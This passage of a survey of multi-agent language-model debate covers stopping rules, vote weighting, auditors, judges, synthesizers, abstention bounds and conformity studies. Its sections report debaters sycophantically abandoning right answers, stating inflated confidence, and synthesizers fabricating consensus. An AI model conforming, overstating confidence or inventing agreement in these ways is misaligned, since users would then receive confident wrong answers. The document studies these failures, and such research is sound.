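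A debate can also stop once further rounds have little effect. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They used seven copies of a model on tasks such as deciding which of two answers is better, and counted how many copies answered each question correctly after every round.

If each debater had the same chance ψ of being right on every question, the counts would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in seven tosses of a biased coin. But some questions are harder than others. A beta-binomial distribution allows for this by letting ψ vary from question to question, with two parameters, α and β, that set how it varies. Hu, Tan and colleagues combine two such distributions because debates tend to end with everyone right or everyone wrong. If k is the number of debaters and Sₜ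 the number who are right after round t, then

Sₜ ~ w · BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BB(k, α₂, β₂)

BB stands for the beta-binomial distribution, and w is the weight of the first one. After each round, software fits the five parameters to the counts from all the questions. It then computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the new cumulative distribution of ψ and the previous one:

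Dₜ = maximum over ψ of |Fₜ(ψ) − Fₜ₋₁(ψ)|

Fₜ(ψ) is the estimated share of questions on which a debater's chance of being right is ψ or less. If the share at or below 50% rises from 30% to 38% in one round, Dₜ is at least 0.08 and the debate continues. It stops when Dₜ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

In 22 combinations of model and test, this rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds. Accuracy was at most 1.03 percentage points lower than after ten rounds, and usually less than half a point lower.

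The rule cannot stop a live debate about a new question, because applying it requires knowing which debaters are right. In practice, it is useful for choosing the number of rounds in advance, based on similar questions with known answers. Software could track the debaters' votes without knowing the answers, but in these experiments many debates settled with all seven copies wrong.

Debate beat a simple vote over seven answers in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and test and lost in six. Its largest loss was with Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, where debate scored 74.0%, compared with 81.8% for the vote and 78.7% for a single answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, generally the strongest model tested, gained from debate on all six tests. Hu, Tan and colleagues also prove that debate beats the initial vote under certain assumptions, including that at least one debater starts with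 the right idea and that debaters' answers are independent once the idea behind them is fixed. The six losses suggest that these assumptions often do not hold.

### Votes and stated confidence

When a debate ends without agreement, a majority vote needs no extra model calls. Weighting votes by confidence, as ReConcile does, might help a well-informed minority. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) shows how, using Estornell and Liu's formula for how other answers affect a debater. If each answer from a majority of m debaters gets a weight of α, together they influence a debater as much as αm unweighted answers.

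In the earlier example, a debater's probability for the right idea dropped from 80% to 33% after it read three copies of a wrong answer. If each copy had a weight of one half, the three would count as one and a half, and the probability would drop only to 59%. This weighting helps only if the wrong answers come with low confidence.

A model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which studied debates between copies of one model, found that confidence after the second round scored 0.606 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right about 58% of the time, less often than those between 60% and 70%, which were right 62.9% of the time.

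Debate can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral's average confidence after debates on hard arithmetic was 98.1%, while its accuracy was 14.4%. On hard exam questions, Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it reviewed its work alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after a debate. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every debater reported the same confidence, so weighting answers by confidence would have changed nothing. Weighting them by each model's accuracy on test questions is safer, and similar weights helped in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments.

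### Scoring the whole debate

A final vote also ignores the earlier rounds. *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a running score for each answer. Every first answer earns 20 points. After an exchange, an answer loses 25 points for each debater that abandons it, gains 30 for each that adopts it and gains 20 for each that keeps it. The software divides these later points by the number of answers each debater has given so far, so after one exchange it halves them. Cui and colleagues give later rounds less weight because debaters are more likely to conform as they read more.

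Suppose four of five debaters first answer 40 and the fifth answers 38. After one exchange, two of the four switch to 38.

| | Answer 40 | Answer 38 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 4 × 20 = 80 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| Abandoned | −2 × 12.5 = −25 | 0 |
| Adopted | 0 | 2 × 15 = 30 |
| Kept | 2 × 10 = 20 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Total | 75 | 60 |

A final vote would give 38 by three to two, but selecting by score gives 40. Selecting by score is better if the two debaters switched out of conformity, but worse if the dissenter had shown them a real error. The score is the same in both cases because it uses only the debaters' answers, not their reasons.

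Cui and colleagues also changed the prompt, warning debaters that some peers might be adversarial and telling them to look for flaws and change an answer only if it was clearly wrong. With one exchange, average accuracy over eight tests was as follows:

| | Final vote | Score for the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 54.06% | 61.41% |
| Critical prompt | 55.73% | 64.43% |

The scoring rule added 7 to 9 points, and the critical prompt added 2 to 3. On questions about knowledge and logic, the scoring rule worked better with the ordinary prompt than with the critical one. Cui and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge change their answers almost at random when given the critical prompt.

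All four versions compared are debates, with no vote over independent answers, so the comparison does not show that Free-MAD is better than not debating. Most of the teams had four debaters, drawn from one weak model and one strong one. A vote among four often ties, and the software then chooses arbitrarily, so some of Free-MAD's gain may come from breaking ties more sensibly.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

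*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* introduces AgentAuditor, which looks for the step where the debaters' reasoning diverges. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each debater's reasoning into steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings into one path and starts a new branch where they differ, forming a tree.
3. At each fork, a model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking facts, logic and the conditions in the question.
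4. If the choice is clear, the software drops the other branches. Otherwise it keeps several and compares them in full at the end.

In the concert problem, all the debaters agree that 48 is 20% too high. One branch continues with 1.2x = 48 and another with 48 − 9.6. The auditor only has to decide which of these steps is right, without reading three complete solutions or solving the problem from scratch.

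AgentAuditor found that a model acting as auditor may simply follow the majority, so it trains the auditor on cases where most of the debaters were wrong and a minority was right. This training requires questions with known answers and a model whose weights the user can train, so AgentAuditor is not purely an inference-time method.

Across four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, debate accuracy averaged 56.3% with a majority vote, 58.1% with a judge and 59.9% with AgentAuditor. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question and the judge used 1,762, not counting the debate. AgentAuditor's benefit was smaller for better models. On GSM8K, it raised debate accuracy by 3.7 points with Llama-3B but by only 0.4 points with Qwen-7B, which already scored 93.6%.

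When the majority was wrong but at least one debater was right, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K and 81.8% on AMC, a harder mathematics test. The judge recovered it in 72.7% of those AMC cases. The two AMC percentages match 9 and 8 out of 11, so the difference may be a single question. On GSM8K questions where the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the majority's answer 97% of the time.

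### Judges

A judge needs no tree or special training, but it may be no better informed than the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) showed that debate helped judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Two debaters who could read the story argued for opposing answers and quoted from it. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debaters.

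Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Both studies concern debate for oversight, but their results suggest that a judge gains most from a debate that provides new evidence.

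*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2026) describes a method for comparing the quality of answers. Advocates argue for competing answers, and a budget limits how long they argue. Hiding which system wrote each answer and giving the advocates varied roles reduced the judges' bias towards answers that were longer or appeared in a particular position. D3 agreed with human ratings better than earlier methods, but people can prefer a fluent falsehood, so this agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

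### Synthesizers

Reports, plans and other long answers rarely match closely enough for a vote. A synthesizer can combine their best parts, but it can also drop a necessary qualification or add a claim that no debater made.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining answers from several models. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered 100 research questions without search and without reading each other's answers. In the system the paper calls a council, Grok 4.6 then wrote an analysis listing their claims, conflicts and sources, and a second Grok call wrote the final answer from that analysis. In direct fusion, Grok combined the three answers in one step. Another model scored every answer against a detailed marking guide.

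| System | Score | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 | 24,035 |
| Direct fusion | 69.1 | 52,584 |
| Council | 71.0 | 70,413 |

The council beat GPT by 6.2 points and Gemini by 8.3. Its half-point lead over Claude could easily be chance, and it generated almost three times as many tokens. It led direct fusion by 1.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), but the provider labelled the Grok version differently on 32 of the direct-fusion answers. On the 68 questions with matching labels, direct fusion won by 1.7 points, so the council led by about 9.4 points on the other 32. A change in the underlying Grok model could explain the council's overall lead over direct fusion.

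The council was better than direct fusion at keeping details that only one of the three models had supplied. It met 51.1% of the marking criteria that exactly one model had met, while direct fusion met 43.7%. On a question about New Zealand's steel market, the council's answer combined one model's employment figures with a warning that they were estimates, and scored higher than any of the three original answers.

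The marking guide does not measure hallucination directly. On a question about insurance for journalists, the analysis did not name a best insurer because the policies' wording had not been compared. The council scored lower than all three models, partly because the guide gave marks for a ranking. A cautious answer can therefore lose marks even if it contains fewer unsupported claims.

Wu's team first described a council in April 2026 and reported that it hallucinated less than single models, but the September version is a different study with different tests. Other figures in circulation may come from yet another version. The blog post *When One Model Isn't Enough (and You Know It)*, by guillermopower, gives hallucination rates of 7.0% for a council of different models and 12.0% for the best single model on 1,200 samples from HaluEval, a hallucination test. None of these earlier rates applies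 to the September system.

A synthesizer may invent an agreement when its sources conflict. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) measured how much of a synthesizer's text the debaters' evidence supported, from 0 to 1. First drafts averaged only 0.288 under severe conflict and 0.183 under little conflict, even though the debaters' answers were well grounded. The paper's remedy is a gate that publishes a synthesis only if it scores at least 0.95. Under severe conflict, the gate rejected 75% of the syntheses and returned a report of the disagreement instead.

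For short answers, a vote is the best starting point because it needs no further model calls and cannot introduce a new claim. An auditor or judge is worth testing when the minority answer is often right. A synthesizer suits long answers, as long as something checks its text against the original answers.

### When to abstain

Every rule for picking an answer can pick a false one, so a system also needs a rule for declining to answer. It could abstain when fewer than four of five debaters agree, when a judge gives the answer a low score or when no document supports it. Developers should set the threshold using questions with known answers, because agreement and confidence don't directly measure the probability that an answer is right. Kohli's study of nine models showed that even unanimous answers can be wrong.

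With enough such questions, a user can put a statistical bound on the risk of accepting a false answer. Suppose the system accepts n answers in a test and all of them are right. If its true error rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no errors in 59 accepted answers, the upper bound on the error rate is just under 5%. Lowering it to 1% requires 299 accepted answers with no errors. The method can still be used if there are a few errors, but the bound is looser. Two errors in 100 accepted answers give an observed rate of 2% and an upper bound of about 6.2%.

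The debaters' errors do not have to be independent, because the test counts the errors of the whole system. If all the debaters share a misconception, the test counts the false answers that result. The bound does depend on three other conditions:

- The test questions must be a random sample of the kind the system will face. A bound from general medical questions says little about rare diseases.
- The models, prompts and documents must stay the same. If a provider updates a model, the user has to repeat the test.
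- The user must fix the threshold before the test. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and reports the best will probably get a bound that is too low, unless the calculation corrects for the number of attempts.

The bound applies to the average error rate among accepted answers, not to each answer. A system could meet a 5% limit overall and still be wrong on 30% of the questions in a small subject area. It could also meet the limit by abstaining on nearly every question, so the share of questions it answers matters too.

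### Training on the results of debates

When many similar questions are expected, training a model on the results of past debates may use less computation than holding a new debate for each question. *Internalizing Self-Consistency in Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to do this, called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Copies of a model debate a set of training questions, and software separates the reasoning that led to the majority's answer from the reasoning that led to other answers. Further training makes the model more likely to reason as the majority did, and it can then answer without a debate.

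MACA does not require right answers, which makes training data easier to obtain, but it also rewards the majority answer when that answer is wrong. Training could then turn an error that varied between samples into one that the model repeats every time, and neither a vote nor semantic entropy would reveal it. Where right answers are available, a user can avoid this by training only on debates that reached them or, as AgentAuditor does, on cases where a minority was right. All of these options change the model's weights, so they work only for models that the user can train.

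## How debates go wrong and how to notice

To tell whether the debaters corrected one another or merely conformed, you need more than the final vote. You need a record of every debater's answer and reasons in every round, which is very easy to keep.

### When a right answer gives way

Conformity does the most direct harm because it makes debaters abandon correct answers the group already had. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three debaters drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each debate had two exchanges after the first answers. For four of the teams, the table compares the accuracy of a vote on the first answers with that of a vote on the last answers.

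| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the drops are small enough to be chance, since each run used only 100 questions per test, but the team of two Llamas and one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every test. Debaters changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to drop a right answer when no peer shared it, and they resisted less in the second exchange.

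In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo identified a group of middle layers that lead models to abandon right answers when other answers disagree. These layers combine how the prompt presents the other answers with how strong the consensus is. Models abandoned between 44% and 98% of their right answers, depending on these two features. Models without post-training behaved the same way, so the weakness does not originate in training on human ratings, a common explanation for sycophancy towards users. Post-training reduced this weakness somewhat.

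Conformity also wastes computation. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang) found that debaters need extra rounds to reach a consensus when they reinforce one another's replies instead of examining them.

### Counting helpful and harmful changes

The most useful check on a debate is to take questions with known answers and count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Some debaters would have changed their answers without a debate, so the count needs a control in which each debater reconsiders alone. The following example uses invented figures. Three debaters answer 100 questions, and 180 of their 300 first answers are right.

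| Change | Reconsidering alone | After reading peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong to right | 15 | 33 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 18 | 27 |
| No change | 255 | 216 |
| Right at the end | 183 | 189 |

Debate added nine right answers, but reconsidering without peers would have added three. The peers therefore account for a net gain of only six, although 84 answers changed.

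Whether debate helps also depends on how good the debaters are to begin with. Here they abandoned 24 of 180 right answers, a harm rate h of 13.3%, and corrected 33 of 120 wrong ones, a correction rate c of 27.5%. If a share a of the first answers is right, the share after the debate is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Debate raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy a is below c/(c + h), which is 67% in the example. The team above rises from 60% to 63%, but at the same rates a team that started at 90% would fall to 81%. A stronger team would probably have better rates, because a debater that is wrong would have more peers that are right. The rates therefore need to be counted separately for each team.

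In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: without seeing its peers, after seeing only their answers, and after reading their reasoning too. Even without seeing its peers, a copy changed its answer 37% of the time. The table sorts the changes by the least information that produced them. The last two rows include only changes to an answer that a peer had given.

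| What it took to change the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When debaters changed their answers after seeing only their peers' answers, they corrected more errors than they introduced. Corrections were at least as common as harmful changes in all eight combinations of model and test that Hao and colleagues tried, but the difference was statistically reliable only in this case. Ferreira's and Fan's experiments also produced more corrections than harmful changes. Wynn and colleagues found more harmful changes than corrections, but they used weaker models and didn't control for changes that debaters would have made alone.

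The corrections did not make the vote more accurate than it was when each copy reconsidered alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time at first, and 77.35% of the time after either reconsidering alone or a full debate. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

One reason is that many debaters that were wrong had no peer with the right answer. This was true of 49% of those that kept a wrong answer when asked again alone, and only 11% of that group faced a majority with the right answer. Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers to see how much support a right answer needed. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

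A single peer can also mislead a debater if its argument is plausible. Hao and colleagues showed three models a peer's wrong answer, either alone or with a false argument written for that question.

| Model | Adopted the bare answer | Adopted the answer with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4% | 54.4% |

These rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. But the false argument made all three models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, so asking debaters for reasons is not enough unless something checks the reasons.

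### Reducing conformity without blocking corrections

Telling debaters to prioritise accuracy does not seem to stop them from abandoning right answers. Wynn and colleagues promised each debater a reward for every right answer and told it to maximise its total reward. The debaters still abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Urging debaters to think independently can prevent corrections as well as harmful changes. Hao and colleagues predicted which debaters were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independent thinking. In this group, changes from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrections fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. When they instead used the answer key to select only debaters that were already right and likely to switch, the prompt raised accuracy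 by 14.6 points. The prompt can therefore protect right answers, but only when there is some evidence of which answers are right, such as a calculation or a document.

Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, warned debaters about unreliable peers. A user proposed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights judged it "correct" or "incorrect", then repeatedly read one another's one-word verdicts and judged again. The researchers had first measured how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer to a question it had answered differently when no user had stated an opinion. Showing debaters a ranking of their peers by this rate raised the majority verdict's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points.

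Once the scores exist, the ranking needs no extra model calls. The right verdict in this test was always "incorrect", so anything that made the debaters more likely to disagree would have raised their accuracy. The real rankings worked better than random ones, which suggests that their content mattered. But the experiment does not show whether the debaters would have supported a user who was right.

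Kasprova and colleagues also measured influence between models by counting how often each debater switched to an answer that a particular peer had held in the previous round. The two small Llama models had a large influence on the others when the debaters had no rankings. Adding the rankings shifted more of the influence to the Qwen models. The same count is useful for diagnosing any debate. If a team's weakest model is among its most influential, conformity is a likely cause.

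Another approach is to control what each debater reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue that passing on only confident answers can make conformity worse, because models are often confident when they are wrong. Their method, DEAR, works as follows:

1. Software scores how similar each pair of debaters' conclusions and reasoning are, from 0 to 1.
2. It converts the scores into an uncertainty for each debater, V / (V + E), where V is the number of debaters and E is the sum of that debater's similarity scores with its peers.
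3. A small network uses these numbers to choose which peers' answers each debater reads next.
4. A second small network sets the randomness of each debater's next answer.

In a debate among three models, a debater whose similarity scores with the other two are 0.9 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 3/4.2, or 71%. If both scores were 0.9, its uncertainty would be 63% whether the shared answer was right or wrong, so similarity alone cannot identify a mistaken majority. The two networks have to train on questions with known answers to learn when agreement is misleading, while the debaters' weights stay the same. Wu, Song and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than existing debate methods on mathematics and general questions and uses fewer tokens.

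A simpler remedy is to use stronger and more varied debaters. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had models debate logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, some always tell the truth and one may do either. Pressure from the majority made debaters less likely to correct themselves, but effective teams overturned wrong majorities. The debaters' reasoning ability and the variety of models in the team mattered most, while the order of discussion and visible confidence scores made little difference.

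### Arguments that change no answers

Prompting debaters to argue is an obvious remedy when they agree too easily, but it may change what they write more than the answers they give. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured the two separately on 50 multiple-choice opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The debaters worked in groups of two or three. A group consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), or Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two open-weight models from other developers. Each debater first answered alone. Then, at every turn, it replied to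 a peer, rated its agreement with that peer's message, and restated its own choice and position. Peers saw only the reply.

Each turn had a friendly, hostile or neutral tone. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground, the hostile one was to test every position and not to agree without a substantive reason, and neutral turns had no added instruction. Across all the groups, debaters strongly agreed with their peer in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The table shows the results for groups of two.

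| Debaters | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Changed their choice, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Mixed families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Hostile instructions mostly moved copies of one model to qualified agreement. Debaters from different families expressed qualified disagreement in 43.7% of hostile replies, compared with 12.0% for the copies. Only 9 of 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated a sample of the replies without seeing the original ratings and matched them 82% to 92% of the time, so the tone had changed the text as well as the labels.

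A debater's answer on its last turn matched its first answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Most changes came after the debater openly conceded. When a peer pushed back and the debater then strongly agreed, it switched in all 35 cases where the debaters came from the same model or family, and in 11 of 20 cases in mixed groups. When it kept disagreeing, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

Qian also read the open-weight models' token probabilities. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% before the discussion and 93.0% once its own answer was in the prompt. This probability barely changed in later turns, even after a peer objected. But after an objection, Qwen's most likely rating of its earlier explanation dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's seldom changed.

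To test stronger opposition, Qian secretly told one debater in each mixed pair to oppose its peer's central conclusion. The peer then expressed qualified disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7%, but changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

The study's questions have no right answers, so it does not measure answer quality, and keeping an opinion is not an error. Many debaters probably agreed from the start. Hao's debaters changed their answers far more often, but on factual questions where the copies had already disagreed. Qian's results do show that a transcript full of objections is poor evidence that the debate affected the outcome. Software should record each debater's answer separately from its reply. If debaters object often but never change their answers, giving them different documents or tools is more promising than a harsher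 prompt. Qian also suggests this, and it worked in the Tool-MAD experiments.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Debaters can also agree on an answer while giving reasons that cannot all be true. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) describe three debaters who recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says that it stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. All three recommend the right drug, but at most one of them can be right about how it works.

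Wang and Yang developed CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment) to detect such cases. It considers only the debaters who gave the winning answer:

1. Software splits each debater's reasoning into steps and compares every step with every step of a peer.
2. A pair of steps scores −1 if a small classifier finds a contradiction. Otherwise its score is the similarity of the two steps' embeddings.
3. Each step keeps its best score with that peer. The software averages these scores for each debater, then averages the two debaters' results.
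4. It rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and averages it over all pairs of debaters.

If one debater's two steps have best scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and its peer's three steps have 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the averages are 0.8 and 0.7. The pair scores 0.75, or 0.875 after rescaling. Wang and Yang also report the similarity alone and the contradiction rate, the share of best matches that are contradictions.

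Wang and Yang tested three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on 500 questions from MedQA and 499 from MedThink-Bench, a medical test with more answer options. One exchange of ordinary debate reduced contradictions but also made the copies' reasoning less alike. They call this combination the consistency illusion.

| Test and protocol | Contradiction rate, before → after | Similarity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
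| MedQA, ordinary debate | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedQA, grounded debate | 11.7% → 9.8% | 0.835 → 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary debate | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.801 → 0.769 |
| MedThink-Bench, grounded debate | 13.7% → 12.7% | 0.836 → 0.914 |

Their remedy, the Grounded Debate Protocol, changes only the prompt. Each debater must make a specific claim and name a medical fact that supports it. In the second round, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend a particular claim by a peer, and it may change its answer only if it sees a better-supported claim or finds an error in its own reasoning. In the atropine case, a debater would have to name the receptor and say whether it accepts its peer's different explanation. The protocol uses about 9% more tokens but no extra model calls.

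Wang and Yang express the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Compared with ordinary debate, the protocol raised the CARA score by 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench, and 1.99 on 100 MedThink-Bench questions with Llama-3.3-70B. Ordinary debate scored lower than independent answers by 0.08, 0.30 and 1.32 standard deviations in the same three tests, though the 0.08 difference could be due to chance.

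The drop in contradictions under ordinary debate is less certain than the drop in similarity. After the debate, about 15% of the questions had no majority answer and so no CARA score. These were probably harder questions with more conflict. If Wang and Yang had counted them all as fully contradictory, the contradiction rate would have been higher after debate than for independent answers. CARA is also a rough measure, since its scores correlated only 0.26 with the ratings of three medically trained annotators on 50 pairs of answers.

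Some of the protocol's gain may come from its uniform format, since the format alone raised the score on MedQA by 0.62 standard deviations before any debate. But the format probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because removing the labels from the text reduced the overall effect by only 6% to 10%.

The protocol did not make the answers more accurate. With Qwen, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than in ordinary debate on both tests, and with Llama it was 6 points lower, though all three differences could be due to chance. More similar reasoning is also not always better, because two sound but different derivations support an answer more strongly than two copies of one derivation. Wang and Yang nevertheless class different but compatible reasoning as a severe failure. The protocol is mainly useful for making conflicts visible. Among the 50 right answers with the lowest scores on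 each test, it raised the number with openly contradictory premises from 2 to 12 on one test and from 1 to 15 on the other, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

### Confident critics

The debater whose job is to find errors may be the hardest to check. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates about how to score an essay. A Constructor argued for a range of scores, and an Auditor challenged the argument. A separate model judged the reasoning of both debaters and flagged critical failures. The researchers tested whether low token probabilities could predict these flags.

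For the Constructor, the probabilities were fairly good at distinguishing arguments with a critical failure from those without one, but they were less good for the Auditor. Given one argument of each kind, they would pick out the faulty one about 80% of the time for the Constructor (a score of 0.804, where 0.5 is chance) and about 63% of the time for the Auditor (0.634). Confidence also matched the judged quality of the reasoning about twice as closely for the Constructor as for the Auditor.

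An objection's fluency and confidence are therefore weak evidence that it is sound. A system that uses token probabilities should set a separate threshold for each role and require the critic to quote the passage or calculation it disputes. These results may not carry over to factual questions, because they cover only essay scoring and compare token probabilities with a model's judgement of the reasoning.

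### Experts lost in a compromise

A team can also give a wrong answer when one of its members knows the right one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu et al., 2026) found that teams of models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert member's performance, even when the prompt told them which member was the expert. The members combined everyone's views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more.

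Simple averaging shows why team size would matter. If an expert correctly estimates a quantity at 100 and two peers say 160 and 190, the average is 150. With five peers who average 175, the team's average rises to 162.5, because the expert's share of the result falls from a third to a sixth. Averaging also limits the damage that one malicious or badly mistaken member can do, and Pappu and colleagues found that compromise made teams more robust to adversarial input. A prompt that told everyone to defer to the expert would remove that protection, which would be dangerous if the team deferred to the wrong member.

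One sign that a debate has gone wrong is a final answer between the best member's answer and the others'. Another is a team score below the best member's. Pappu and colleagues advise comparing every team with its best member.

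## Testing whether debate helped

A team of debating models may beat its best member only because it generates more answers, even if the debate itself doesn't help. Separating the two effects requires comparing debate with a method that uses the same amount of compute but involves no exchange between models.

### Designing a fair test

For short answers, the natural baseline is self-consistency with the same models, documents and instructions. If the debate uses different models, the baseline should sample answers from all of them. Testers should tune both methods on one set of questions and compare them on another. Motger and colleagues propose describing set-ups in a machine-readable form, which would make their accuracy and cost easier to compare.

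"Equal budget" can mean several things. In the earlier cost example, three debaters wrote six answers over two rounds, which cost as much as seven independent samples. With eight debaters, the 16 answers cost as much as 28 samples. Researchers have matched methods by number of answers, reasoning tokens, running time and context window, and some of their disagreements come from that choice.

Both methods should answer the same questions, because the informative cases are those where only one of them is right. If debate alone is right on b of n questions and the vote alone on c, the difference in accuracy and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

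(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the experiments by Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Llama's debates corrected 47 wrong votes and spoiled 37 correct ones on 300 questions. Debate therefore led by 3.3 percentage points, but the interval runs from −2.6 to 9.3, so the result doesn't show whether debate helped. The margin is ±6.0 points when the vote and the debate are compared question by question, and would be ±7.9 without that pairing. Narrowing the paired margin to ±2 points would take about 2,700 questions, and many debate studies use 100 to 300.

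Accuracy alone is not enough to show that debate reduced hallucination or inconsistency. For short answers, the tester should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For longer answers, the tester has to split each answer into claims, and the person or model checking the claims should not know which method produced them. To measure inconsistency, the tester can run each method several times on every question and see how often its final answers match.

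### Early tests against voting

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues ran one of the first comparisons with equal numbers of answers. They repeated Du and colleagues' debate between three copies of GPT-3.5, using the same prompts, on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
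| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate beat the vote over three answers, as in the original paper, but lost when the vote used as many answers as the debate. The 2.1-point gap at six answers might be due to chance, but the 5.2-point gap at nine is too large to be chance. The comparison still gave debate an advantage, because it did not count the tokens that debaters used for reading. Huang, Chen and colleagues concluded that debate works mainly as another way of reaching consistency, with the models settling on an answer instead of counting votes.

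*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with other prompting methods on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. No method scored highest on all seven. On MedQA, the best version of Du's debate scored 64%, self-consistency 60% and Liang's adversarial debate 58%. Medprompt, which uses worked examples, shuffled answer options and a vote instead of debate, scored 65%.

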